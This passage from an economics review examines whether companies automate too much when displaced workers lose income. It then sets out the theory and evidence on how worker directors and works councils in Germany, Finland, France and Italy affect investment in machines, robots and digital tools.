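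More depends on η, the share of lost pay that displaced workers recover. If it is 100 per cent, companies automate 70 per cent of tasks, which is also the share that maximises their joint profits. If it is higher, they automate too little. For example, if displaced workers move to jobs that pay 20 per cent more, each automated task adds 10 cents to the industry's sales, but the company that paid for it receives little more than 1 cent of that. Companies then automate 71 per cent of tasks, although 80 per cent would maximise their joint profits, and the right policy is to subsidise automation.

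New tasks could push η above 100 per cent, and Falk and Tsoukalas mention skilled work on data centres and energy as possible examples. They expect η to stay below 100 per cent in most economies, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, argues from comparative advantage that people will have work even if machines do everything better, because output is still higher when people and machines divide the work according to what each gives up by doing it. This is a reason to expect jobs, but it does not determine their wages. If everyone found a new job at half the old pay, η would be only 50 per cent.

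The model also covers only one industry. Falk and Tsoukalas think this understates the problem, since displaced workers cut their spending in other industries too. But the model also doesn't allow a cheaper product to attract spending from other industries. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* that when automation makes something cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the industry needs more workers than before. British weavers gained from cheap yarn in this way until weaving was automated too.

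The joint-profit benchmark leaves out customers' gains from lower prices. Companies in the basic model produce the same output whether people or AI do the work, so when spending falls, prices fall, and customers gain part of what owners lose. The best rate of automation would be higher if the benchmark counted those gains and lower if it counted workers' lost wages.

Better AI widens the gap. If AI produces more per task than a worker, a company that automates can also hope to take customers from its rivals. These gains cancel out when all companies automate, but the hope of winning them still leads each company to automate more.

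Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, object that the model covers only one period. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that over a longer time, excessive automation could get worse, because companies cannot easily undo their AI investments, or ease, because displaced workers gradually find new work.

Nobody has tested the model against data. Its clearest prediction is that profits would fall in industries with many competitors as they lay off large numbers of people, whereas most theories predict that a cheaper technology raises profits. Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to check this, and suggest looking first at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks.

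### A trap that companies could leave together

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, start from the same loss of demand but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They study local service companies, such as law firms and design studios, that already use AI. Each company either keeps a team of specialists who work with the AI or lets the AI take over much of the team's work. Clients pay more for the team's work, but the company owes salaries even when business is slow, while AI fees rise and fall with the number of client jobs.

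Suppose a company keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after AI fees if it has a team, and 70 cents if it does not, and the team costs $200,000 a year. The team is worth keeping if annual sales exceed $1 million. If other local employers keep their teams, local people have money to spend, the company's sales are $1.2 million, and its team adds $240,000. If the others automate, sales fall to $800,000, the team adds only $160,000, and the company lets it go as well.

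In Banerjee and Wang's model, companies keep their teams if they expect others to do the same, and every company earns more that way than if they all automate. Both outcomes are stable, so companies can get stuck automating. Falling wages make this less likely but still possible. A payment from companies that automate to those that keep teams would be enough to bring the teams back, and it could then end. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, companies automate whatever their rivals do, so restraining them requires a tax for as long as displaced workers recover less than their old pay.

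Which account fits better depends on how much each company's payroll supports other companies' sales, and on whether clients keep paying more for work that involves specialists. Banerjee and Wang assume that clients do. If AI alone came to match a team, companies would have no higher margin to protect, and they would automate regardless of what other companies did.

The two models also differ on the effect of ownership. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the gap narrows when owners spend their profits in the industry. In Banerjee and Wang's model, local ownership keeps dividends in the region, but automated companies still send a larger share of each sale to an AI supplier elsewhere. The trap can therefore arise whoever owns the companies, and more local ownership can widen the range of technologies for which it exists.

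## How could worker control change what is automated?

Companies in the seven-company model automate too much because each one ignores the sales that its rivals lose when it lays people off. Worker directors and works councils could make a company count what its own workers lose, but they do not represent its rivals. Their influence could also make owners less willing to invest at all. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2022) treats their effect on the use of robots and digital tools as ambiguous in theory. The arguments on each side lead to different predictions about how fast companies automate and which machines they choose.

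### Owners who expect to share the return

In 1976, Germany extended equal board representation for workers to most companies with more than 2,000 employees. In *Rights and Production Functions*, Jensen and Meckling (1979) predicted that workers who gained control of a company would begin "eating it up" by turning its assets into consumption. They expected investors to then hold back their money, leaving the country with less capital, more unemployment and lower labour income.

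The general form of this argument is called hold-up. Once a company has paid for a machine, it usually cannot get all the money back, so workers can demand higher pay and the company will still prefer running the machine to selling it. Owners foresee this, so they count the extra pay as a cost before buying and turn down some machines that would otherwise be worth having.

Suppose a machine costs 100 and has a resale value of 40. Workers can claim a fifth of what the company gains by running the machine instead of selling it. If the machine brings in 110, that gain is 70 and the workers get 14. The owners are left with 96, which is less than they paid, so they do not buy a machine that would have produced 10 more than it cost. They need a return of at least 115. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, set out the general rule. If the machine costs *c*, sells second-hand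 for *c′*, and workers claim a share φ, owners require a return of

*c* + (*c* − *c′*) × φ/(1 − φ)

If codetermination raised the workers' share from a fifth to a third, the required return would rise from 115 to 130. If the company could resell the machine at full price, the required return would be 100 whatever the workers' share. Cardullo and Sulis (2023), in *Unions and investment in intangible capital*, expect the largest effects in industries where much of the investment can't be recovered, and smaller effects where a company can credibly threaten to move its capital abroad. By the same logic, hold-up should matter less for an AI system rented by the month than for a line of robots, though it could still matter for the money spent on fitting the AI into the company's work, which the company can't get back.

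The formula assumes a fixed workforce, but a machine that replaces workers also removes people who could claim part of its return. Presidente (2022) finds more investment in industrial robots in countries with labour-friendly institutions, especially in industries with high sunk costs, and suggests that companies automate partly to keep workers from claiming the returns. Higher wages in those countries could also explain some of the pattern, but they less easily explain why sunk costs matter. If Presidente is right, worker power could discourage investment in equipment that needs skilled staff and encourage investment in machines that need hardly any.

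The prediction can also reverse if workers have a say in the investment itself, which Jäger and colleagues add to the model. The workers in the example pay none of the purchase price, so they favour any machine that brings in more than its resale value of 40. If a machine brought in 80, they would gain 8 and the owners would lose 28. Workers with full control over investment would therefore buy too many machines, and the company would invest the efficient amount at some point between full worker control and full owner control. Owners earn less than if they had decided alone, even when investment moves closer to the efficient level, which may be why few adopt codetermination voluntarily.

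Workers with a say over investment may push for machines that raise their pay. They would have no such reason to vote for machines that took their jobs, so their influence should favour equipment that the present staff will operate. Managers who would rather run a larger company than pay dividends may support them. In Germany, Jäger and Schoefer found that companies with worker directors had, if anything, slightly more capital per worker, contrary to the hold-up prediction that worker power reduces investment.

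### Information, retraining and a larger share for workers

The case for works councils starts with information that managers and workers don't share with each other. Freeman and Lazear (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, consider a company that wants its staff to work faster because it is in trouble. Workers can't tell whether the company is in trouble, because managers would like them to work faster in good years too.

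Suppose a job is worth 30 to a worker at the normal pace and 26 at a faster pace, and a job elsewhere is worth 22. Workers who cannot tell good years from bad and always refuse to speed up get 30 in good years, but in bad years the plant closes and they get 22. If good years are more likely than bad ones, refusing is worth more on average, so the plant eventually closes even though everyone would have preferred the faster pace to closure. A council with access to the accounts can confirm that a year is bad. Freeman and Lazear quote a manager who called councils "more credible than management" with such news. Workers who hear that a plant must automate or close face the same problem, and a council could help in the same way. Companies will share their accounts too rarely by choice, because workers who see proof of a bad year will conclude that any year without such proof is good.

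Workers also know things that would help a company automate well, such as which steps of a job a machine would get wrong. They may keep quiet if they could lose pay or work by sharing what they know, and Freeman and Lazear argue that they will speak openly only if they have some control over how the company uses what they say. In one of the cases they describe, management told the works council how much an engineering facility had to save to stay open and left the plan to the workers. Some schemes that managers had thought infeasible worked.

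Consultation takes time, and Freeman and Lazear compare it to a huddle in American football. A team with time for two quick plays, each with a 29 per cent chance of a touchdown, has a 49.6 per cent chance of scoring at least once. If it instead spends half that time in a huddle and then runs one play with a 50 per cent chance, it does slightly better. Consultation wastes time if both sides already know the same things. A council that asks good questions about a new machine is likely to delay the purchase but improve the choice, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly the opportunity would pass.

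Job security also affects retraining. A skill that is useful at only one company loses its value when the worker loses the job, so people who fear dismissal have little reason to learn it. Freeman and Lazear expect workers with strong works councils to invest more in such skills, and to make concessions that encourage the company to invest in capital. That makes it cheaper to introduce technology that changes jobs without removing them, which should shift companies towards augmentation.

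The difficulty is that a stronger council also gets workers a larger share. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the shape of Freeman and Lazear's argument, in which some worker power improves decisions and too much leaves management without enough control:

| Council's power | Total surplus | Workers' share | Workers get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
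| Weak | 110 | 25% | 27.5 | 82.5 |
| Moderate | 120 | 35% | 42 | 78 |
| Strong | 110 | 45% | 49.5 | 60.5 |

Owners would choose a weak council and workers a strong one, but the total is largest at a strength in between. If a council also costs 5 to run, a weak one leaves the owners with 78.75, so they will set up none, although the total would still be higher with a weak council. This is Freeman and Lazear's argument for creating councils by law. American employers set up councils voluntarily in the 1920s, and at their peak these covered about 10 per cent of workers in manufacturing, mining, transport and public utilities. Most companies abandoned them in the 1930s, and many cut wages and jobs without consulting anyone when business worsened. Freeman and Lazear think councils fit best where unions and employers settle most pay for a whole industry, because the council is then less able to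 use its power to raise wages.

Worker representation could affect what is automated even before anyone proposes a machine, by changing how companies divide work into jobs. *Coevolution of Job Automation Risk and Workplace Governance* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2021) argues that employers who cannot rely on workers' commitment prefer simple, repetitive jobs, because the work is easy to monitor and the workers are easy to replace. Such jobs are also the easiest to automate, and workers who dislike them have less reason to organise. Where workers do have representatives, they can promise effort in return for more varied work. Both patterns are stable, so a workplace can keep dull, automatable jobs even when owners and workers would both prefer the alternative. In surveys from 35 European countries, Belloc and colleagues found that workers with representation had jobs with a lower risk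 of automation. They do not claim that representation caused this, and their measure of risk is how well a job's tasks suit a machine, not whether a company has automated them.

### Counting what the displaced worker loses

Better information can improve a company's decisions without changing its goal, but worker representatives may also make the company count workers' losses that it would otherwise ignore. In the earlier example, a worker earns 30 an hour and could earn 22 elsewhere, and a machine does the job for 27. If the company buys the machine, it saves 3 an hour and the worker loses 8. If the company gives both amounts equal weight, it does not buy the machine.

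In that example, a company that looks only at its own saving buys all four machines, which cost 29, 27, 21 and 15. A company that also counts the worker's full loss buys only the two that cost less than 22, which are the two that raise total output. As a company gives the loss more weight, it drops the least profitable machines first. It drops the machine at 29 once it counts more than an eighth of the loss, and the machine at 27 once it counts more than three-eighths. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, apply this reasoning to German works councils. If a company bears part of the cost of displacement, a machine has to be more profitable to be worth buying, so there should be less so-so automation.

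| | Company counts only its own saving | Company also counts the worker's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Machines bought | 4 | 2 |
| Average saving per machine | 7 | 12 |
| Company's total saving | 28 | 24 |
| Change in total output | −4 | +8 |

The average saving rises because the company rejects the weak projects, even though it uses the machines no better. Larger productivity gains per robot in companies with works councils could therefore reflect this selection, better use of the robots, or both. The company's own profit from automation is lower, so its owners would not see the change as an improvement.

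The worker could also keep the job by accepting less pay, as with the earlier offer to work for 26. Any wage between 22 and 27 would save the job from the machine that costs 27, but no wage the worker would accept is low enough to save it from the machine that costs 21. Bargaining over pay therefore leads to the same decision about each machine as counting the worker's loss, but the worker ends up with at most 27 instead of 30. Jäger and colleagues mention that some observers credit part of the stability of German employment to pacts between companies and worker representatives to prevent layoffs or bankruptcy. Such pacts would be a natural way to agree on trades of this kind.

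A third option is retraining. If the company can move the worker to another job that is worth 28 an hour and pays 28, the worker's loss falls from 8 to 2. The machine at 27 is then worth buying, provided that retraining costs less than 1 for each hour the worker later spends in the new job. Worker representation would then change what happens to the worker but not whether the company buys the machine.

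### What happens if only some competitors have worker representatives

Adding one term to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model is enough to represent a company that gives weight to its workers' lost pay. The formula and figures below come from this extended model and do not appear in their paper.

Suppose a company treats each dollar that its own workers lose as a loss of θ dollars to itself. In the seven-company example, displaced workers recover 30 per cent of a $1 wage, so each automated task costs them 70 cents. The company then automates a share of its tasks equal to

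[*s* − ℓ/*N* − θ(1 − η)*w*]/*k* = 0.65 − 0.70θ

When θ is zero, the rate is the familiar 65 per cent. When θ is 0.43, it is 35 per cent, which maximises the seven companies' joint profits. A worker who loses a dollar spends 50 cents less in the industry, and six-sevenths of that, about 43 cents, would have gone to rivals. A company that counts 43 cents of each dollar its workers lose as its own loss therefore behaves as if it were counting its rivals' lost sales. This holds however much of their old pay displaced workers recover.

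The effect on profits depends on how many of the seven companies behave this way:

| Companies that give this weight to workers | Change in their profit per task | Change in the other companies' profit per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.5 cents | +1.5 cents |
| 4 | 0 | +6 cents |
| 6 | +3 cents | +9 cents |
| 7 | +4.5 cents | – |

If one company holds back on automation, it loses 4.5 cents per task, while each of its six rivals gains 1.5 cents because the workers it kept go on spending. If all seven hold back, each gains 4.5 cents. A law that restrains every competitor can therefore raise their profits, but a law that restrains only a few large companies lowers those companies' profits and helps the exempt ones. Competition from abroad has the same effect as an exemption.

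Even if only one company automates less, its workers' income rises by 21 cents per task, far more than its owners lose. Workers could in principle accept slightly lower pay to cover the owners' loss. But the gain goes to the people whose jobs the company would otherwise have automated, and part of the pay cut would fall on colleagues who were never at risk.

No law sets θ, and a third of the seats on a board does not amount to a weight of a third, because shareholders can outvote workers. The weight could also be too high. At a weight of about 0.93 or more, the company automates nothing, and if all seven companies did that, each would give up the 6.1 cents per task it could earn at the joint optimum.

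### Present workers and future ones

Worker representatives answer to the current employees who elect them, whom economists call insiders. Suppose the worker who earns 30 is about to retire, and the company can either hire a successor or buy the machine at 27. If it buys the machine, no current employee loses anything. The person who would have got the job earns 22 elsewhere instead of 30, but has no vote. Total output falls by 5, as before, but this time both the owners and the worker representatives can agree to the purchase.

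Insiders may therefore slow automation without reducing it in the end. If 5 per cent of the original workforce leaves each year, a company can automate 35 per cent of its jobs in seven years without dismissing anyone. Current workers would keep their jobs, which matters most for those who would struggle to find other work. But there would be fewer openings for people looking for a first job or trying to move into a better one.

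*Unions and Automation Risk*, which follows establishments over time, fits this account. It finds that automation could increase the hiring of junior and unskilled production workers, but that unions cancelled out the increase. The study attributes this to unions' incentive to protect incumbent workers whom automation harms. Jäger and colleagues note that incumbent workers might even want a smaller workforce, because more capital per worker can raise the pay of those who remain.

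Current workers can also disagree about automation. Freeman and Lazear point out that when an issue splits the staff, the majority can win every seat on a council that the whole workforce elects together. If a new machine threatens 30 per cent of the staff and makes the other 70 per cent more valuable, such a council could approve the purchase because its voters gain, even though it harms the minority.

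### Predictions for pace and direction

| Theory | Pace | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Hold-up | Slower, most of all where the company cannot recover its costs | Away from equipment that needs skilled staff, and possibly towards machines that replace them |
| Workers share in investment decisions | Faster | Towards machines that the present staff will operate |
| Voice | Slower at first because of consultation, then unclear | Towards augmentation, through retraining and more varied jobs |
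| Company counts displaced workers' losses | Slower | Away from so-so automation, towards machines with large productivity gains |
| Insiders | Slower where people hold the jobs, not where jobs fall vacant | Towards machines that replace future hires |

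## Do worker directors change investment in machines?

Companies with workers on the board should buy fewer machines if hold-up is a serious problem, and more if workers mainly use their seats to press for investment. Economists have tested this with laws in Germany, Finland and France that gave workers board seats in only some companies, depending on when the company was founded or how many people it employed. Companies just on either side of the cutoff should otherwise be much alike.

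The studies measure fixed capital, which includes buildings and vehicles as well as machines, and usually divide it by the number of workers. Suppose a company has 100 workers and fixed assets worth €5 million, or €50,000 per worker. Any of these decisions would raise the figure to about €55,000:

- It buys welding robots for €500,000 and moves the welders to other jobs.
- It buys better tools for the welders for €500,000.
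- It builds a warehouse for €500,000.
- It buys nothing and dismisses nine people.

Only the robots are automation, so more capital per worker may mean more machines, but it is weak evidence of whether they replace workers. Capital per worker would also largely miss a company's use of AI rented as a service, which adds little or nothing to its fixed assets.

### Germany: companies founded before and after 10 August 1994

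From 1952, German stock corporations generally had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, even if they had far fewer than 500 employees. In 1994 parliament abolished this rule for new corporations, to bring them into line with limited liability companies, but kept it for existing ones as part of a last-minute compromise. As a result, corporations registered by 9 August 1994 must still have worker directors, while those registered later cannot have any until they have more than 500 employees.

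Jäger and colleagues compared corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. Because older companies might differ from younger ones anyway, the researchers made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules did not change. They left out companies with fewer than ten employees and those that belonged to the state or entirely to one family. Founders do not seem to have delayed registration to avoid worker directors, and the two groups of corporations survived equally often.

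Hold-up works through pay, but worker directors raised pay by an estimated 0.4 to 2.3 per cent, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The data make an effect above about 4 per cent unlikely. Workers with board seats did not get a larger share of productivity gains either. With or without worker directors, a company with 10 per cent more value added per worker paid only about 0.7 per cent more. Capital did not fall, and if anything it was higher in companies with worker directors, both in total and per worker.

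### How much more capital?

The first version of the study became known for a much bolder result. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that companies with worker directors had 40 to 50 per cent more long-term capital. In their 2026 overview, Jäger and Schoefer describe the same companies as having, if anything, "slightly higher capital intensity". The working paper and the published version differ in several ways:

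| | Working paper (2020 version) | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies studied | A larger sample over a longer period, from several collections of company accounts | Companies that also appear in matched social security records |
| Fixed capital | 40 to 50 per cent larger | If anything, larger |
| Value added per worker | 16 to 21 per cent higher | 2 to 8 per cent higher |
| Pay | 0.5 to 1.2 per cent higher, with effects above 5 per cent unlikely | 0.4 to 2.3 per cent higher, with effects above 4 per cent unlikely |
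| Division of value added | Capital's share 8 points higher, compared with 30 per cent | Labour's share 3 points lower, compared with 73 per cent, but not statistically significant |

Jäger and colleagues explain that the published version focuses on wages and uses the social security sample, while the earlier working paper covered a broader set of financial results. Even in the working paper, the estimate of 40 to 50 per cent had a wide margin of error, which excluded zero but allowed for much smaller effects.

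A rough calculation also supports a smaller figure. If capital earns 30 per cent of value added and nothing else changes, 45 per cent more capital per worker should raise value added per worker by about 12 per cent. The published version reports a rise of 2 to 8 per cent, which would imply 7 to 29 per cent more capital per worker. "Slightly higher" is therefore the safer description. The NBER's web page for the study by Jäger and colleagues still shows the larger figure next to the revised abstract.

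### Did the extra capital replace workers?

Owners might buy machines because workers have gained power, as Presidente suggests for industrial robots. In the working paper, Jäger and colleagues argue against this explanation. Companies with worker directors had slightly, but not significantly, higher employment. They also outsourced less. The share of sales they produced themselves was about 16 percentage points higher than the 43 per cent in companies without worker directors. A company that wanted to escape its workers' influence would more likely have handed labour-intensive steps to suppliers. The November 2019 version also reports a moderate shift towards skilled workers. The abstract of the published version mentions neither outsourcing nor skills.

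These results make large-scale replacement unlikely, but they do not rule out automation. A company that takes over work from its suppliers needs people to do it, so it can automate some of its old tasks without reducing total employment. The rise in capital's share could come from automation or from taking over steps that need a lot of equipment. The increase in skilled workers could mean that the new equipment needed skilled operators, or that machines had taken over simpler jobs.

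The extra investment may not have benefited owners. The company accounts contain no data on dividends, so companies might have paid for their larger capital stock by giving shareholders less. The sample also consists mostly of small companies, and fewer than 10 per cent had more than 500 employees.

### Finland: a right to be heard

In 1991 Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation, though a much weaker one than in Germany. Managers and workers may agree on any arrangement, and many choose an advisory council. If they cannot agree, workers may fill a fifth of the seats on the board or the management group, whichever the company prefers, but they have no vote on the choice of managers or on pay. Surveys suggest that 50 to 60 per cent of eligible companies have some form of representation, and only about a quarter of those use this legal default.

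*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes up to 1997 in companies that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with changes in companies that had 50 to 149. Capital per worker rose by 3.5 per cent more in the larger companies, with a margin of error from 5.9 per cent less to 12.9 per cent more. Some companies crossed the 150-employee threshold, and by 1991 only 64 per cent of the larger group still had at least 150 employees. The effect of the right to worker directors would therefore be about twice as large, roughly 8 per cent, and just as uncertain. A collapse in investment looks unlikely, but the data do not establish a rise.

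The effect on productivity is clearer, with value added per worker rising by 6.7 per cent more in the larger companies. Capital earns 42 per cent of value added in this sample, so the estimated increase in capital explains only about 1.5 points of this rise. Most of the gain probably came from something other than new equipment. Better communication is a plausible source, since representatives described passing on information as their main task.

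Job losses are more direct evidence about displacement than the figures on capital. The share of workers who left their company each year without moving straight to another job fell by about 2 percentage points, or 14 per cent, while job-to-job moves hardly changed. If companies had responded to worker representation by replacing people with machines, job losses should have risen. Harju and colleagues also cite studies that link worker directors to fewer dismissals in Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Germany.

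However, the Finnish data cover a deep recession. In the published study, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) kept the findings on productivity and job losses but noted that the fall in job losses came from this period. A company that expects its orders to return has reason to keep staff through a recession, but a task that a machine has taken over does not usually come back. Representatives who can prevent layoffs in a recession may therefore have less success against automation.

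### France: one or two seats in a hostile climate

German and Finnish employers are used to cooperating with worker representatives. In France, relations between unions and employers are more hostile, so any damage from worker directors should be easier to see there. A 2013 law required private companies with at least 5,000 employees in France to have an employee director, or two if the board had 12 or more members. A 2015 law lowered the threshold to 1,000, and the newly affected companies had to fill the seats by their first annual general meeting after 1 January 2017.

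In *A Seat at the Table*, Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke (2025) studied, from 2011 to 2019, companies close to the new threshold, with 750 to 1,250 employees in the widest sample. Since 2002, companies with at least 1,000 employees have also had to offer retraining leave in collective dismissals, so simply comparing companies above and below the line would mix the effects of the two rules. They therefore looked at what changed after 2015, using difference-in-differences and difference-in-discontinuity. The latter measures the jump in an outcome at exactly 1,000 employees and checks whether it changed after the reform.

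Mina and colleagues' estimates for capital intensity are all close to zero. With difference-in-differences in the widest sample, the margin of error runs from about 10 per cent below the pre-reform average to 12 per cent above it. Companies may have changed what they invested in. The estimates for the share of investment that went to intangible assets, such as software and patents, are all positive, but only one of the six is even weakly significant. When the sample is split by sector, service companies moved investment towards intangible assets and production companies towards tangible ones, but splits like this produce many estimates, and a few will look significant by chance.

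The share of jobs on fixed-term contracts was about 5 per cent before the reform and fell by 1 to 2.2 percentage points in most estimates. Companies may have made temporary staff permanent, which would help those workers, or hired fewer temporary staff, which would protect existing staff at the expense of people looking for work. The evidence that fewer people left their jobs is weaker. Difference-in-discontinuity estimates show the yearly separation rate falling by 1.4 to 3.6 points, but only the largest fall is clearly significant, and difference-in-differences estimates show almost no change. French records do not follow people from one year to the next, which also makes it hard to tell layoffs from voluntary departures.

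Of the results in these studies, the one for production companies comes closest to investment without displacement. Tangible investment rose and separations fell by 1.8 to 10 points. But the sector includes construction, transport and telecommunications as well as factories, and the study does not record what the companies bought.

Board committees do much of a board's detailed work and prepare decisions for the full board. *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* (Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux, 2025) found that employee directors appointed under the earlier French law, from 2013, had limited access to these committees, which may help explain why so little changed. It found no significant effect on company performance.

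### Ten reforms in 14 countries

A reform could also affect companies it does not cover, for example by changing what workers elsewhere ask for. To look for effects on whole economies, Jäger and Schoefer studied ten major codetermination reforms with the economist Shakked Noy, using data from 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019. They compared each country that passed a reform with a weighted mix of other countries that had developed similarly before it.

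They found no significant effect on wage growth, labour's share of income, productivity growth or growth in GDP per person. If the reforms had greatly increased or reduced automation, labour's share would probably have moved. But the margins of error are wide, so a modest effect could easily go unnoticed. Some of the reforms, such as Germany's in 1976, also came before industrial robots were common.

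### Why the effects are small

The simplest explanation is that worker directors are nearly always in a minority. *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, an Economic Policy Institute paper, quotes a French representative who, since 1999, had "never managed to overturn a vote". Some decisions are also made before the board meets. One Finnish representative told Harju and colleagues that "everything comes already decided". Representatives have more influence over daily working conditions. The Economic Policy Institute paper reports that more than 90 per cent of Swedish directors credit them with a large impact in this area. They may therefore affect how a company introduces a machine more than whether it buys one.

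Many European companies also consult their workers without any legal duty. In a European survey that Harju and colleagues analysed, 80 per cent of managers in companies with worker representatives reported consulting staff, but so did 64 per cent in companies without them. Finnish workers rate their own influence at work higher than workers anywhere else in Europe do, even though their representatives report some of the weakest influence. A formal seat adds little where managers already listen but might add more where they do not, which is a reason for caution about applying these results to the United States. The French results are some evidence against this idea, since the effects there were not much larger despite a more hostile climate.

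Jäger and Schoefer's third explanation is that industry-wide wage agreements, employment law and cooperative habits already deal with many of the problems that worker directors might solve. Works councils are one example in Germany, but the effect of worker directors on wages was no larger in industries where councils are common. In 2008 Finland extended the requirement for workplace representatives to companies with 20 to 29 employees, which are too small for the board-level right, and this had little effect either. Overlap with workplace representatives is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the small effects in Finland.

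Weak rights may also shape how worker representatives behave. Jäger and colleagues point out that when shareholders can win every vote, worker directors have to be moderate to find allies among the shareholders. This weakness could explain the cooperation that researchers observe, and worker directors with more votes might act differently.

### Missing evidence on stronger rights

The British occupation authorities introduced full parity in German coal, iron and steel in 1948, and a German law confirmed it in 1951. It covered the sector's large companies all at once, so researchers have no similar companies there to compare them with. Detailed company data for that period do not exist either. Jäger and colleagues cite one study, by the economist Jan Svejnar, that compared wages in these industries with wages in others and found that parity raised them by about 6 per cent. The study used industry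 averages, so it could not follow individual companies.

In other industries, several studies compare companies just above and below 2,000 employees, the threshold for equal representation. Harju and colleagues report that these studies' estimates of the effect on wages range from a fall of about 3 per cent to a rise of nearly 7 per cent. But workers already hold a third of the board seats at companies below the threshold, so the comparison cannot measure the effect of workers going from no seats to half. Companies also move back and forth across the threshold as they hire and dismiss people.

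Better tests are rare because countries seldom change their codetermination laws, and they tend to pass strong ones when unions are powerful enough to win other reforms too. In the Nordic countries, codetermination arrived alongside shorter working weeks and new social insurance, so its separate effect is hard to measure.

Jensen and Meckling warned that investors would withhold their money if workers gained control of a company. The best evidence comes from reforms that gave workers at most a third of board seats, and often just one or two. It shows that this much representation does not deter investment, but it does not show what would happen if workers could outvote the owners on whether to buy a machine.

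## Do works councils change how robots are introduced?

Studies of works councils measure automation more directly than studies of worker directors, because they use surveys in which managers report whether their plant has robots. A German council can only comment on new machinery but has more power over dismissals, retraining and pay grades, so it should have less influence on whether a plant adopts robots than on what happens to workers when it does. The evidence mostly fits this, though some of it is weaker than it first appears, and all of it predates generative AI.

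### Do plants with councils have fewer robots?

Plants with works councils are more likely to have robots, but mainly because they are larger. In the German survey that Findeisen and colleagues use, 43 per cent of the plants that bought their first robots between 2015 and 2018 had a council, compared with 24 per cent of manufacturing plants that had no robots in those years. Among plants of similar size, age, industry and skill level, those with a council were 0.4 percentage points less likely to start using robots, which is not statistically significant. But only 1.6 per cent of all plants started using robots in this period, and the margin of error runs from 1.2 points less likely to 0.4 points more likely, so the comparison cannot rule out that councils prevented or delayed many purchases.

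*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, by the economists Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini, is the largest comparison, covering more than 20,000 workplaces across the European Union in 2019. It counts any works council, union or similar body as worker representation. About a quarter of workplaces had one, 7 per cent used robots and 45 per cent used digital tools to analyse data. Within the same country and industry, workplaces with representation were 7 percentage points more likely to use robots and 15 points more likely to use the digital tools. After the economists also adjusted for size, age, staffing and market conditions, the gaps shrank to 1.4 and 3.8 points. Since the measured factors explain at least three-quarters of each gap, unmeasured ones might explain the rest.

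Where managers reported that representatives had at least moderate influence on training, robots were 2.9 points more common than in workplaces without representation. Where representatives had little or no influence on training, the gap was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. The three economists take this as a sign that representatives help companies reorganise work around new technology. But the gap was almost the same, 2.8 points, where representatives had influence on dismissals, so robots may be more common where representatives are strong in general.

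The survey gives less support to Presidente's idea that employers buy robots to escape workers' bargaining power. Past strikes did not explain the link between representation and robots. The link also appeared only where employers and unions set most wages above company level, so local representatives have little influence on pay.

*Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2020), an earlier version of the study, tried to test whether representation causes the difference by using the fact that local representation is more common where an industry or national wage agreement applies. Representation was again associated with more robots, but such agreements can also raise wages, which might encourage automation directly. The paper also called the data-analysis tools artificial intelligence, but the survey question covers any digital tool for analysing data, so the answers are poor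 evidence about AI as people now use the term.

The published version turns to an Italian law that lets workers insist on representation in companies with more than 15 employees. The economists compared about 2,400 companies with between 10 and 20 employees:

| Outcome | Difference above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Company has worker representatives | +9.3 points |
| Invested in digital tools such as data analytics or cybersecurity | +5.7 points |
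| Invested in robots | +0.7 points (margin of error −1 to +2) |
| Share of employees in training | +3.5 points |

Hiring, departures and the number of jobs did not change at the threshold. The effect on digital tools is suspiciously large, though. If it came entirely from the 9.3% of companies that gained representatives, about 60% of those companies would have had to invest because of them. Stricter rules on unfair dismissal and access to a short-time work scheme also begin at 15 employees. The economists tried to account for these, but the size of the effect suggests that representation was not the only cause. Companies this small rarely buy robots, so the comparison also has little bearing on factories.

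German data on digital technology point slightly the other way. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2018), in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, used a 2016 survey in which managers rated their plant's digital equipment against the rest of their industry on a scale from 1 to 10. The question covered technologies ranging from autonomous robots to cloud services. Plants with a council scored 5.8 and otherwise similar plants without one scored 6.1. One possible reason is that councils have a say over monitoring devices, and networked machines nearly always record data on workers' performance. Managers therefore have to persuade the council before installing the equipment, which takes time.

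The pattern reversed in plants where every job was physically demanding. Those with a council scored 5.7 and those without scored 5.6, perhaps because councils welcomed machines that did the heavy lifting. This reversal was no longer statistically significant once Genz and colleagues reweighted the plants to make the two groups more alike, while the overall gap of 0.3 points remained. That gap is small and depends on managers' opinions of their own plants. Genz and colleagues warn that workers sometimes set up a council because they have heard about planned technology, and they draw no conclusion about cause.

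Schneider, Stettes and Vogel found no significant link between works councils and digitalisation in a company survey by the employer-funded German Economic Institute. About 10 per cent of companies had a works council, whether or not they were highly digitalised. In 2018, more than 90 per cent of managements either agreed with their council from the start or negotiated a joint solution. None of these studies points to a large effect on adoption in either direction, though a council may delay some kinds of equipment and speed up others.

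Representation may also affect which tasks people do. Belloc and colleagues studied job design using surveys of nearly 44,000 European workers in each of 2010 and 2015. They found that the link between representation and less automatable jobs was strongest for people with less education. If the same workplaces also have more robots, this may be because machines have already taken over the repetitive tasks and left people with more varied ones. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the study partly accounts for earlier automation.

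### What happened to workers when robots arrived

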